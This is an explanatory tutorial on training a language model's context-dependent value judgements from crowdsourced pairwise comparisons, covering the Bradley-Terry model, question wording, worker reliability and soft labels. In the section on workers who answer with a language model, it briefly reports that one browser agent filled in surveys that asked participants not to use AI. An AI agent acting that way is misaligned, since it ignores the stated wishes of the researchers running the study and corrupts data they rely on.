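# Training a Model's Conditional Value Judgements on Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons: How Much Data Is Needed and How to Read Small-Sample Results

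## Comparing two outcomes in a stated context

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can answer questions about what is better or worse, and further training can change its answers. One way to do this is to recruit workers through an online platform, describe a situation to them, and ask which of two things would be better in it. Researchers then train the model a little more on the replies, so that its value judgements move towards the workers' own. A small team can afford a few hundred such questions. Whether that is enough, and how far to trust a good test result based on so few, depends first on what a single question measures.

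The unit of data is the conditional comparison, a question or answer of the form "outcome A is better than outcome B under context C". An outcome is a described state of affairs, such as an alarm going off. The context is the stated circumstances under which the worker compares the outcomes. For example, a loud alarm at 3 a.m. is worse than silence on an ordinary night but better if the house is on fire. A worker who gives both answers isn't contradicting themselves, because the contexts differ. A model that learned the general rule "alarms are worse than silence" would give the wrong answer when the house is on fire.

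An unconditional preference, such as "silence is better than a loud alarm", leaves out the context. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if the speaker means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, apply Sen's distinction to the questions that people who train chatbots put to their annotators. They argue that the answers to many of these questions, perhaps most, are non-basic judgements, because some further fact could reverse them. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. Writing the context into the question is one way to supply that fact.

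A rating attaches a number to one thing on its own. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training chatbots, Lambert gives the example of an annotator who awards 4 out of 5 to a sentence about Paris being the capital of France. If the annotator instead compared two answers about Paris, we would learn only which was better, and both could be excellent or dreadful. In the burning house example, the alarm wins its comparison, but the night as a whole would still get a low rating.

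In most published work on pairwise comparisons, an annotator reads a prompt and two chatbot replies and picks the better reply. A conditional comparison of outcomes is between states of the world rather than pieces of text. The difference matters because a reply that describes a terrible event can be a very good reply. The mathematics is the same, though, with the prompt in place of the context and the replies in place of the outcomes. Any result about reward models (models that score chatbot replies) that depends only on this mathematics therefore also applies to value scores for outcomes.

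### Three things that go by the name of context

The C in a conditional comparison stands for a described situation, such as a house on fire at 3 a.m. A team can also give the worker a criterion, which is an instruction about what to consider when judging. If the criterion is only how well the household sleeps, the worker should choose silence even during the fire. Workers also bring their own backgrounds, which the written comparison doesn't include. Someone who once lost a home to a fire and someone who lives with a faulty smoke detector may well weigh the same description differently.

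Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the first two kinds appear side by side. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza and comes with two possible essays, one about nutrition and history, the other about economics. The prompt alone doesn't determine which is better. The economics essay is preferred if the criterion is that the essay should consider the economic impact on the food industry, or if the scenario is a student preparing for a business studies competition. If the scenario is a nutrition class instead, the preference reverses. They also wrote user profiles, descriptions of a person that stay the same across many prompts, which in effect state the judge's background explicitly.

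Crowd workers rarely come with such a profile. According to Lambert's lecture, a reward model combines many things in a single score, including the qualities of the text, the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and the influence of the question's framing. A model can respond to the situation and the criterion because its input text includes both. That text omits the worker's background, so training can only mix it into the scores as an assumption that readers of the dataset can't see.

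### All else equal

A worker who says that the alarm is better than silence in a fire means that it is better if nothing else important differs, not that every night with an alarm is better than every night without one. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *CP-nets* with an example from the philosopher Hansson, who was choosing a living-room table with his wife and told her that a round one is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better if its height, wood, finish and price are much the same as the square one's. Philosophers call this a preference *ceteris paribus*, "all else equal".

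A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records many such preferences together. For each feature of an outcome, the user names the other features that can affect her preference about it, which the paper calls its parents. She then ranks the feature's possible values for every combination of parent values. In the paper's dinner example, the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. He prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. The two wine rules are conditional comparisons, with the soup as the context. Together with the preference for fish soup, they rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white. Without the soup preference, the wine rules can only rank dinners that have the same soup.

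The exact definition goes as follows. Divide the features into three groups X, Y and Z, and fix Z at some value z. X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y, given z, if for all values x₁, x₂ of X and y₁, y₂ of Y

x₁y₁z is at least as good as x₂y₁z exactly when x₁y₂z is at least as good as x₂y₂z.

In the alarm case, X is alarm or silence, z is the fire, and Y is everything else. The condition requires that the answer stay the same whatever Y is, as long as Y is the same on both sides of the comparison. This is a strong requirement because Y includes whether anybody is at home, and in an empty house far from any neighbour the alarm does little good. Whoever writes the contexts therefore has to include every fact that could plausibly reverse the answer, and rely on workers to assume that everything else is normal.

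All-else-equal statements are also weak because they don't specify trade-offs, as Boutilier and colleagues point out. If someone prefers quiet to noise and safety to danger, in each case with the other feature held fixed, we still can't infer whether she would choose a quiet, dangerous night over a noisy, safe one. To find out, a team has to ask her to compare two outcomes that differ in both respects.

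A worker whose preference reverses between two contexts cannot be indifferent between those contexts, all else equal, so the context is not neutral to her. The paper shows this with a small example, adapted here to the alarm. A worker prefers the alarm in a fire and silence otherwise, and says she is indifferent between fire and no fire, all else equal. She then prefers fire with an alarm to fire with silence. Because of her indifference, she finds fire with silence exactly as good as no fire with silence. She prefers no fire with silence to no fire with an alarm, which she finds exactly as good as fire with an alarm. She would therefore have to prefer fire with an alarm to itself, which is impossible. Her two answers about the alarm still don't reveal which context she would rather be in.

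### From comparisons to value scores

To train a model on comparisons, a team needs a link between the answers and some number that training can adjust. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each outcome in each context a value score u(A, C), and it makes the chance that a worker prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

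P(A over B given C) = σ(u(A, C) − u(B, C)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and zero into one half. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out this form for chatbot replies, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) sets it out for outcomes in a context.

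Suppose that on an ordinary night the alarm scores −1 and silence scores 1. The difference is −2, and σ(−2) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, so about 12 per cent of judgements should favour the alarm, whether because of odd tastes, misreading or careless clicking. Now suppose that in the fire the alarm scores 3 and silence scores −1. The difference is 4, and σ(4) ≈ 0.98.

Training runs this calculation in reverse. The scores start out wherever the model puts them, and an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, changes them so as to make the recorded answers more probable. The quantity that it reduces is the loss, which for one comparison is

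loss = −ln σ(u(better, C) − u(worse, C)),

where "better" and "worse" follow the recorded answer and ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer for the ordinary night is "silence", the loss is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If it is "alarm", the loss is −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13. Equal scores would give 0.69 either way. The strength of the push on the score difference equals the probability that the model gave to the answer nobody recorded, so a surprising "alarm" pushes with a strength of 0.88 and an expected "silence" with 0.12. One mistaken answer to an easy question thus pulls about seven times as hard as one correct answer to it. In a dataset of millions this hardly matters. In a few hundred comparisons it might.

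A language model outputs probabilities for words, so a team has to choose how to get a single score from it. The common way, described in Lambert's book, is to add a small layer that converts the model's final internal state into one number. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) do without this layer. They score a reply with a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model in training gives the reply and the probability it gave the reply before training. Neither method gives a useful score before training, because the new layer starts untrained and the ratio starts at 1. To compare a model before and after training, a team needs a score that is available at both times. For example, it can present the context and the outcome and take the log-odds of the next word being "good" rather than "bad".

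The Bradley-Terry model is a debatable assumption about people. Lambert objects in his lecture that the theory behind a single utility number requires stable, consistent preferences, whereas real preferences drift, depend on framing, have several dimensions and are sometimes circular. If workers prefer A to B, B to D and D to A in one context, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. The model can still be a useful approximation that often works well, as Lambert describes it in his book. Stating the context removes only one of these problems.

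An incompletely stated context leaves some of that source of disagreement in place. Pitis and colleagues assume that the reader assigns probabilities to the fuller situations that a short description might mean. In their idealised version, the score difference for the short description is the average of the differences in those situations, weighted by their probabilities. If the question mentions only an alarm at 3 a.m. and a worker puts the chance of a fire at p, then with the scores above, her difference between alarm and silence is 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2, which is positive when p exceeds one third. Two workers with identical values can therefore give opposite answers because one of them suspects a fire. Pitis and colleagues note that standard training on pooled answers doesn't actually aggregate this way, but the example shows how a disagreement about facts can look like a disagreement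 about values.

### What the scores leave open

Take any function c that depends on the context alone and add it to every score, so that u′(A, C) = u(A, C) + c(C). In a comparison within one context the addition cancels:

u′(A, C) − u′(B, C) = u(A, C) + c(C) − u(B, C) − c(C) = u(A, C) − u(B, C).

The predicted probabilities, the loss and the number of comparisons the model gets right all stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues call two scoring functions equivalent if they differ only in this way, and state as a lemma that equivalent functions give the same distribution of preferences. The table shows how this affects the alarm.

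| Context | u(alarm) | u(silence) | Difference | Chance of "alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| House on fire | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| House on fire, 10 subtracted | −7 | −11 | 4 | 0.98 |

With the original scores, a burning house with an alarm (3) appears better than a quiet ordinary night (1). After the subtraction, it appears far worse (−7 against 1). The second reading is the sensible one, but comparisons made within contexts cannot support it, however many the team collects, because they don't show whether one context is better than another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says of chatbots that the zero of the score is arbitrary for each prompt and that a raw score is not an absolute measure of value. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws the same conclusion for whole subject areas. If training comparisons never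 cross between areas, comparing scores across them is "not grounded".

The size of the differences between scores does matter. Doubling every score changes the prediction about workers from 0.12 to 0.02 for the ordinary night. The same outcome still has the higher score, so a simple count of right answers would not change.

How much the open constant matters depends on the use. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured its effect on selecting good replies from a pool that spans many prompts. They used six reward models to score four replies to each of 378 prompts. People had rated every reply for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The top-scoring 30 per cent of replies had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference replies to the same prompt. This left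 the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected replies fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six models.

Three of those six models had been trained on pairwise preferences, and they lost quality as well. So in practice, the constants that pairwise training leaves free held some information about which prompts had good replies, presumably a by-product of what the underlying language models had already learned. This is only weak support for comparing scores across contexts, because accuracy within prompts does not reveal when the constants are bad. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the version without the target was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1 against 75.3 per cent) but selected replies that people had rated 0.118 points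 lower. The remedy is to collect data that cross contexts, either ratings or answers to questions such as whether a fire with an alarm is better than a quiet ordinary night.

### An invented project of 400 comparisons

A fairly small hypothetical project will illustrate the arithmetic. A team writes 100 contexts and four comparisons for each, which makes 400 comparisons. It recruits 40 workers and collects three judgements on every comparison, where a judgement is one worker's answer to one comparison. That makes 1,200 judgements, or an average of 30 per worker. The majority answer among the three becomes the comparison's label, and the team trains and tests on these labels.

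The model has already gone through pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text from a very large general collection. In an example from Lambert's book, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model straight out of pretraining, correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 and then continues with stray fragments of web pages. Many models get further general training as chat assistants before a small team receives them. In the invented project, "base model" means the model as the team received it, before it has trained on any of the comparisons. Such a model has already learned from a great deal of writing about fires and alarms, so it should do better than chance from the start.

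Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a small, specific dataset. The team fine-tunes the model on the 320 comparisons from 80 of the contexts. The other 20 contexts and their 80 comparisons form the held-out set, which the team uses only to measure accuracy, and not to train the model or make choices about training, such as when to stop. The team splits the data by context, so every held-out comparison concerns a context that does not appear in the training set. However, the same workers answered questions in both sets.

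Some comparisons are held out to detect overfitting. A model with billions of adjustable numbers can lower its loss on the 320 training comparisons by learning coincidences, such as a phrase that happens to appear with the winning outcome, and then do no better, or even worse, on new comparisons. Lambert notes that people most often train reward models with only one pass through the data to avoid this. A held-out set doesn't protect against distribution shift, where the cases a model is used on differ systematically from those it was trained and tested on. If all 100 contexts describe household emergencies, the 80 held-out comparisons are weak evidence of how the model would judge outcomes in a hospital.

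A model gets a comparison right if it gives the higher value score to the outcome labelled better. Each label reflects the choice of at least two of three workers, so a model could be right on every item while sharing all of the workers' mistakes. The base model gets 56 of the 80 held-out comparisons right (70 per cent), and the fine-tuned model gets 64 (80 per cent). Random guessing would get about 40 right.

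## Collecting the comparisons from crowd workers

The invented team has 400 comparisons to write and 1,200 judgements to buy. Three much larger collections show how others have gone about it.

The oldest set of comparisons is the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they were for the person in them. In one pair, a person's mother insists on text messages during a first date in one scenario and on coming along in the other. Seven other workers then judged each pair again, and about 23,000 pairs remained.

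OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge chatbot replies to contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Each person saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four replies to each. They then rated six criteria for a good reply, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. A ranking of four replies implies six pairwise comparisons, so 1,000 people could produce up to 120,000. The six comparisons from one ranking aren't independent, though, because ranking A above B and B above C also places A above C.

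Meta's Community Alignment is the largest of the three, with 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built it after finding that the usual way of producing options leaves out much of what people want (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

### Writing and pairing the outcomes

A language model can write the outcomes for almost no money, but its options may leave out some workers' values. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 21 models, took four replies at a time, and checked whether any of the four expressed traditional rather than secular values, or values that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none did. A worker with traditional values can't express them by choosing among four secular replies, however many comparisons the team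 buys. When the researchers asked for all four replies at once and told the model to represent diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent on average.

Crowd workers wrote the ETHICS scenarios, and some pairs are nearly identical. In one pair, the scenarios differ only in whether the narrator ate an apple or a laundry detergent pod. Such pairs are useful because a model can't get them right from the general topic or length of the text. Hendrycks and colleagues also threw out sets of scenarios on which the relabelling workers disagreed substantially. This suits a test of basic moral knowledge, but the disputed cases may be the ones that matter to a team that wants to change a model's judgements.

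The team next chooses which outcomes to pair. Four outcomes in one context make six possible pairs, and the hypothetical team has the budget for four. If it asks about A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, each outcome appears twice, and the comparisons can reveal circular answers. The team should also repeat some pairs in a second context where the better outcome changes, as with the alarm on an ordinary night and in a fire. Without these reversal pairs, a model could ignore the contexts and still do well.

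### Wording the question

Here is a version of the alarm question that is good enough to use:

> It is 3 a.m. A family of four is asleep upstairs. A fire has started in the kitchen and nobody has noticed it.
>
> Which would be better for the family?
>
> 1. A loud alarm sounds in the house.
> 2. The house stays silent.
>
> Give your own opinion, even if you think most people would disagree. Assume that everything not mentioned is normal and the same in both cases.

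A bad version is "Would you rather have a life-saving alarm or silence at night?" The word "life-saving" gives the answer away. The question doesn't say whether there is a fire, so each worker has to guess. "Would you rather have" could be about the worker's own bedroom or about what to buy. Nearly everybody would pick the alarm, so the data would look excellent, but a model trained on them would learn that alarms are better than silence on any night, whether or not there is a fire.

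A question that asks which outcome is better needs to say for whom. An alarm might save a family and also wake a nurse next door who has just come off a long shift. If the question doesn't say whose interests count, some workers will think of the family and others of the whole street, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. The ETHICS instructions specify the person in the scenario.

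The team also has to choose whether to ask workers for their own opinions or for their view of what most people think. Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to rank from the perspective of a typical person from the US, while Zhang and colleagues asked people which reply they preferred. If 70 per cent of workers prefer outcome A and nearly all workers know that it is the popular choice, asking for their own opinions would produce a split of about 70 to 30, while asking what most people think would produce perhaps 95 to 5. Both splits favour A, but the second understates the minority and partly measures how well workers can predict each other's opinions. If they predict badly, even the majority can come out wrong. A team that wants the model to move towards its workers' values should therefore ask for their own opinions.

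A task can also ask both questions about the same pair, which saves the worker from reading a second description. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university annotators saw two answers side by side and said which looked more human and which they would rather endorse. They were told to treat the two judgements separately, but it is unclear whether people can do this.

### Sides, ties and records

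The order of the two outcomes should be random for every item. Suppose one judgement in ten comes from a worker who clicks the left-hand option without reading it. If the team always puts the expected winner on the left, all of those clicks confirm its expectations. Random ordering splits them about evenly between the two outcomes, so they only add noise.

Some workers will want to answer that the outcomes are equally good, and others that they can't tell. The first answer is a value judgement, while the second usually means that the context lacks a fact. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow either answer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses 6,858 votes on websites built by AI agents, removes every tie. This is simple, but the remaining pairs are easier on average, so accuracy on them overstates accuracy on all the pairs the team might have asked about. Davidson's extension of the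 model keeps ties and gives them their own probability. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for comparisons of paintings. The invented team instead offers the answer "I can't tell from this description" in a small pilot and rewrites any context that attracts it. The team then drops the option for the main round so that three judgements always produce a majority, although this forces some workers to guess.

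For each judgement, the team should store the comparison, a code for the worker, the answer, the side on which each outcome appeared and the time taken. According to the ETHICS documentation, the researchers did not save their raw data, so nobody can check how close the seven-worker votes were. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) relies on the share of annotators who chose each side of a comparison, so it could use only the small part of one source dataset that had two or more labellers per comparison. Worker codes let the team remove an unreliable worker's answers and recompute the labels, and also test the model on workers whose answers were left out of training.

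### Recruiting and paying

Crowdsourcing platforms let a client filter workers by country and by approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. Hendrycks and colleagues also required workers to pass a qualification test before writing scenarios. Such a test should check whether workers understand the task. If it rejects people for value judgements the team considers wrong, the team has partly chosen its results in advance. Filters also narrow the range of people whose values the data reflects.

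Bonuses can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) paid their labellers roughly $15 an hour, plus bonuses that depended on how well their answers agreed. This discourages careless clicking, but it also rewards workers for guessing what the others will say instead of giving their own opinions.

If each judgement takes 30 seconds, 1,200 judgements take ten hours and cost $150 at $15 an hour, before platform fees. Each of the 40 workers spends about 15 minutes and earns $3.75. The staff time needed to write 100 good contexts will cost the team far more, so underpaying the workers would save very little.

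### Pairwise answers or ratings

The team could instead ask workers to rate each outcome from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods. They had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, once by rating them and once by comparing them in pairs. They turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for the pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings.

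Pairwise comparison probably did better than rating because one person's 4 is another person's 3, a problem that disappears when people only choose the better of two things. The pairwise method also used far more judgements (45,900 against 3,750), but its advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. The judges were experts assessing paintings, so the result is only a rough guide to how crowd workers would judge outcomes.

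One advantage of ratings is that each can be used in several comparisons. A worker who rates four outcomes in each of 100 contexts gives 400 answers, which imply up to 600 comparisons within contexts and many more across them. But if two outcomes both get a 5, the ratings don't show which is better. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid a coarse scale.

Zhao and colleagues combined the methods. They took the order from the pairwise comparisons and used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points for the scale. They converted comparisons into scores with two different procedures, and the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.282 on the five-point scale without the fixed points and 0.157 with them. For the invented project, a few dozen ratings could similarly help to fix the constants that comparisons within a context leave undetermined.

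### How much better?

A worker gives the same label, "alarm", whether the alarm is slightly better than silence or a matter of life and death. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this is a fundamental problem and prove that no training method can always find the best model from such labels alone.

The alarm example illustrates the proof. Suppose the team must choose between two models. Model 1 correctly prefers the alarm in a fire but wrongly prefers it on an ordinary night too, and Model 2 wrongly prefers silence in a fire but correctly prefers it on an ordinary night. Two people both prefer the alarm in a fire and silence otherwise, but one cares mostly about survival and wants Model 1, while the other cares mostly about sleep and wants Model 2. They give identical answers to the comparisons, so however many comparisons of this kind the team collects, any method that uses only those answers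 must pick the same model for both people, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

One reply to the theorem is to use the share of workers choosing each side. The theorem assumes that answers are fixed and free of error, but real answers vary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 98 per cent share implies a larger difference in value than an 88 per cent share. Whitfill and Slocum respond that a share may measure only how obvious a difference is. Nearly everybody prefers a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two shares are almost equal even though the medical choice matters far more.

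This objection seems right, and a small project also has a more basic problem. With three judgements per comparison, the only possible shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If 85 per cent of all workers prefer A, three workers will all choose it 61 per cent of the time. If 98 per cent prefer it, they will all do so 94 per cent of the time. The team can therefore infer little from one unanimous vote about which case it is in. Shares are still worth keeping as a record of disagreement, but they are a poor measure of importance.

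Crowd workers can also give a graded answer instead of a plain choice. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse of two chatbot replies with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. In one experiment, two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say directly which model she preferred. Training on the amounts favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on plain choices.

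The results from ordinary chatbot training are much weaker. On held-out comparisons, the model trained on amounts matched the preferred reply 51.6 per cent of the time and the one trained on choices 51.1 per cent, both barely above chance. When the researchers gave more weight to comparisons with larger amounts, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent, but they did not report error bars for these. The labellers agreed with each other only about 67 per cent of the time on a small check set, and no money changed hands. Money is also an awkward unit for many values, because what a worker would pay for something like an alarm in a fire depends on how much money she has.

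Other scales avoid money. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people made 42,235 comparisons of images by moving a slider between −1 and +1 for each of several criteria. Rating six criteria at once tired them, so the researchers showed three. CoVal offers some evidence that graded answers are informative. Hitzig and colleagues used people's ratings of the criteria to score new replies, then asked people to rank them. The higher-scoring reply won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. It won only slightly more often than chance when the scores were close, and more reliably when they were far apart.

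The hypothetical team measures success by counting the model's right answers. Asking workers how much better one option is probably wouldn't raise that count much, but it would help the team see which of the fine-tuned model's 16 remaining errors are serious. A second click for "slightly better" or "much better" is enough for this, even though nobody can say how many slight improvements equal a large one.

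### Catching careless answers

The simplest check is to show a worker the same comparison again later with the sides swapped. A worker who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves every time. One who clicks at random has a 50% chance of passing one check and a 25% chance of passing two. The repeats should be easy comparisons, because a careful worker can change their mind about a close one. Two repeats for each of the 40 workers add 80 judgements, which the team keeps separate from the other 1,200.

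An attention check is a question whose answer anyone reading it would know, such as an instruction to choose the second option. A worker who clicks at random has only a 1 in 16 chance of passing four checks with two options each. Questions that test whether the worker has understood the context work the same way. The team shouldn't use a contested value question as a check, since that would remove people for disagreeing.

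The time a worker takes is a third signal. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* kept votes only from users who had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes on the websites. For a three-line description, the lower limit would be a few seconds. The team should set its limits after the pilot but before looking at any accuracy results, because otherwise it may choose limits that exclude the workers whose choices the model predicts wrongly.

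### Workers who answer with a language model

These checks are designed to catch bored humans, but a chatbot processes every word and passes most attention checks easily. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often participants used chatbots in a survey about drones and privacy, which the researchers ran in July and August 2025. They suspected anyone of using AI who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted it. Where they had disabled pasting, they judged the responses individually.

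| Platform and condition | People | Suspected of using a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The gap between Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and MTurk is too large to be due to chance. The differences within Prolific could easily be due to chance, because 8 per cent of 50 is four people. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk also had a drawback, because 29.4 per cent of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

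Some of the usual ways of detecting AI use failed. Suspected users took longer than the others (a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the difference was not statistically significant), so a minimum time wouldn't catch them. None of the Prolific participants admitted to using AI. A question about the shape of a red ball worked surprisingly well. Suspected users mostly wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while others mostly wrote "round" or "a circle".

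In February 2026 Xu and Malkin also tested three browser agents, programs that can fill in a survey without any help. Google's Gemini agent refused all 90 attempts. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. A request not to use AI is therefore worth including, although these products change quickly and a determined user could write a cleverer prompt. Asking participants afterwards whether they used AI also takes little effort. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of people who run crowdsourcing studies, asked its own respondents this.

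All of this evidence comes from surveys in which people had to type. A pairwise comparison needs only a click, which leaves no pasted text to inspect. How often workers use language models to decide what to click is unknown, though the rate may well be lower because clicking is already quick. In the drone survey, 67.4 per cent of suspected language-model users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, against 90.9 per cent of the other respondents. The leading chatbots got this question right, which suggests that some suspected users had a chatbot write their typed answers but clicked carelessly themselves. The invented team can ask each worker for a one-sentence reason on two or three items, so that it has some text to inspect. In Community Alignment, 44 per cent of the annotations include an explanation.

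Chatbot answers are worse than random clicks in a dataset meant to correct a language model. Random clicks are wrong in both directions, but a chatbot is likely to be wrong where the base model is wrong, so its labels reinforce the errors the dataset is supposed to remove. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 models and found that they share many of their leanings.

In the worst case, the workers' chatbots always agree with the base model and the human workers always agree with each other. If the base model's 70 per cent accuracy holds for the whole set, it is wrong on about 120 of the 400 comparisons. The label on one of these is wrong when at least two of its three judgements come from a chatbot. If chatbots produce 8 per cent of judgements, the chance of this is 3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.018, so about two labels are wrong. If they produce 83.7 per cent, the chance is 0.93 and about 111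 labels are wrong. With the same error rate in the held-out labels, the base model would appear to get about 78 of the 80 held-out comparisons right instead of 56, and the team might conclude that there was nothing to fix.

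## Disagreement between workers and the noise ceiling

Workers who read every question carefully will still disagree. Suppose each judgement has a 0.8 probability of matching the majority view among everyone the team could have recruited. Three judgements on one comparison would then be unanimous 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52 per cent of the time, so about 192 of the invented team's 400 comparisons would be split two to one.

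These splits can have different causes. In each comparison below, two workers chose the alarm or sensor and one chose the alternative.

- A fire has started in the kitchen. The dissenting worker chose silence after two seconds, then chose the alarm when the same question came back with the sides swapped.
- There is a smell of smoke in the house. The dissenting worker chose silence and explained that the neighbours probably have a wood stove.
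- A frail man of 85 lives alone. A sensor could phone his daughter whenever he gets out of bed at night. The dissenting worker thinks he should be able to walk around his own home unwatched.

The kitchen answer is careless, so the team should drop it and buy another. If the team keeps it as a minority opinion, the model will learn that some people want families left asleep during a fire. The smoke question is ambiguous, and the workers will probably agree once the team rewrites it to say where the smoke comes from. The sensor question divides people who value safety and privacy differently, and neither better workers nor a longer description will change that. If the team drops the dissenter on that question, its data will show a consensus that doesn't exist.

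Repeated questions and written reasons help to tell these cases apart, but not perfectly, because a worker who contradicts herself about the sensor isn't necessarily careless. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports studies that put the same controversial scenarios to the same people several times and measured how stable each person's answers were.

Majority voting turns all three splits into the same kind of label. If 65 per cent of the population favours the sensor, a majority of three workers will favour it 72 per cent of the time. The other 28 per cent of labels record the minority's view as if everyone held it.

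How to treat disagreement between workers depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. If workers stand in for the designers, disagreement is mostly noise and a majority label is fine. If they supply evidence, a majority label suits a question of fact, but the share of votes is better for a question about what a community believes, because the division of opinion is what needs estimating. If they have authority to decide as representatives of the public, majority rule is the usual starting point, though it needs a moral argument. The invented team wants to move its model towards its workers' values, so it has reason to keep the vote shares.

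### Weighing workers by reliability

A team can give more weight to workers who seem more reliable. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes the classic method, which comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). It starts with the majority labels and counts how often each worker agrees with them. It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to workers who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In general, each worker gets a table of error rates, with separate rates for each possible correct answer. With two outcomes in random order, one accuracy figure per worker is enough.

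Suppose one worker with an accuracy of 0.9 chooses the alarm and two workers with an accuracy of 0.6 each choose silence. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds on the alarm are (0.9/0.1) to (0.6/0.4)², or 9 to 2.25. The alarm is therefore the right answer with probability 0.8, even though most of the workers chose silence.

Workers' accuracies are hard to estimate in a small project. Each worker gives about 30 judgements, so even if the team knew every right answer, its estimate for a worker with a true accuracy of 0.8 could easily be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95. Khetan and colleagues note that with three to five labels per item, the method gains little over majority voting. With one label per item it fails, because every worker agrees with their own label and so looks perfect.

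Khetan and colleagues get around this by comparing each worker's labels with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels. This makes sense for labelling objects in photographs, but it is risky when the labels are meant to correct the model, because workers who share the base model's mistakes, or who ask a chatbot, may look the most reliable.

Dawid and Skene also assume that each comparison has one right answer. If 12 of the 40 workers put privacy ahead of safety, they will repeatedly be outvoted on questions like the one about the sensor. The method will then treat them as unreliable and discount their answers to other questions too.

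### Training on the share of votes

Instead of choosing a winner, the team can train on the share s of workers who preferred outcome A, often called a soft label. If d is the difference between the value scores of A and B, the loss becomes

loss = −s ln σ(d) − (1 − s) ln(1 − σ(d)).

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = s. For a vote of two to one, the best score difference is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas training on the majority label keeps pushing the scores further apart. When every comparison has the same number of judgements, training on shares is equivalent to using each judgement as a separate training example.

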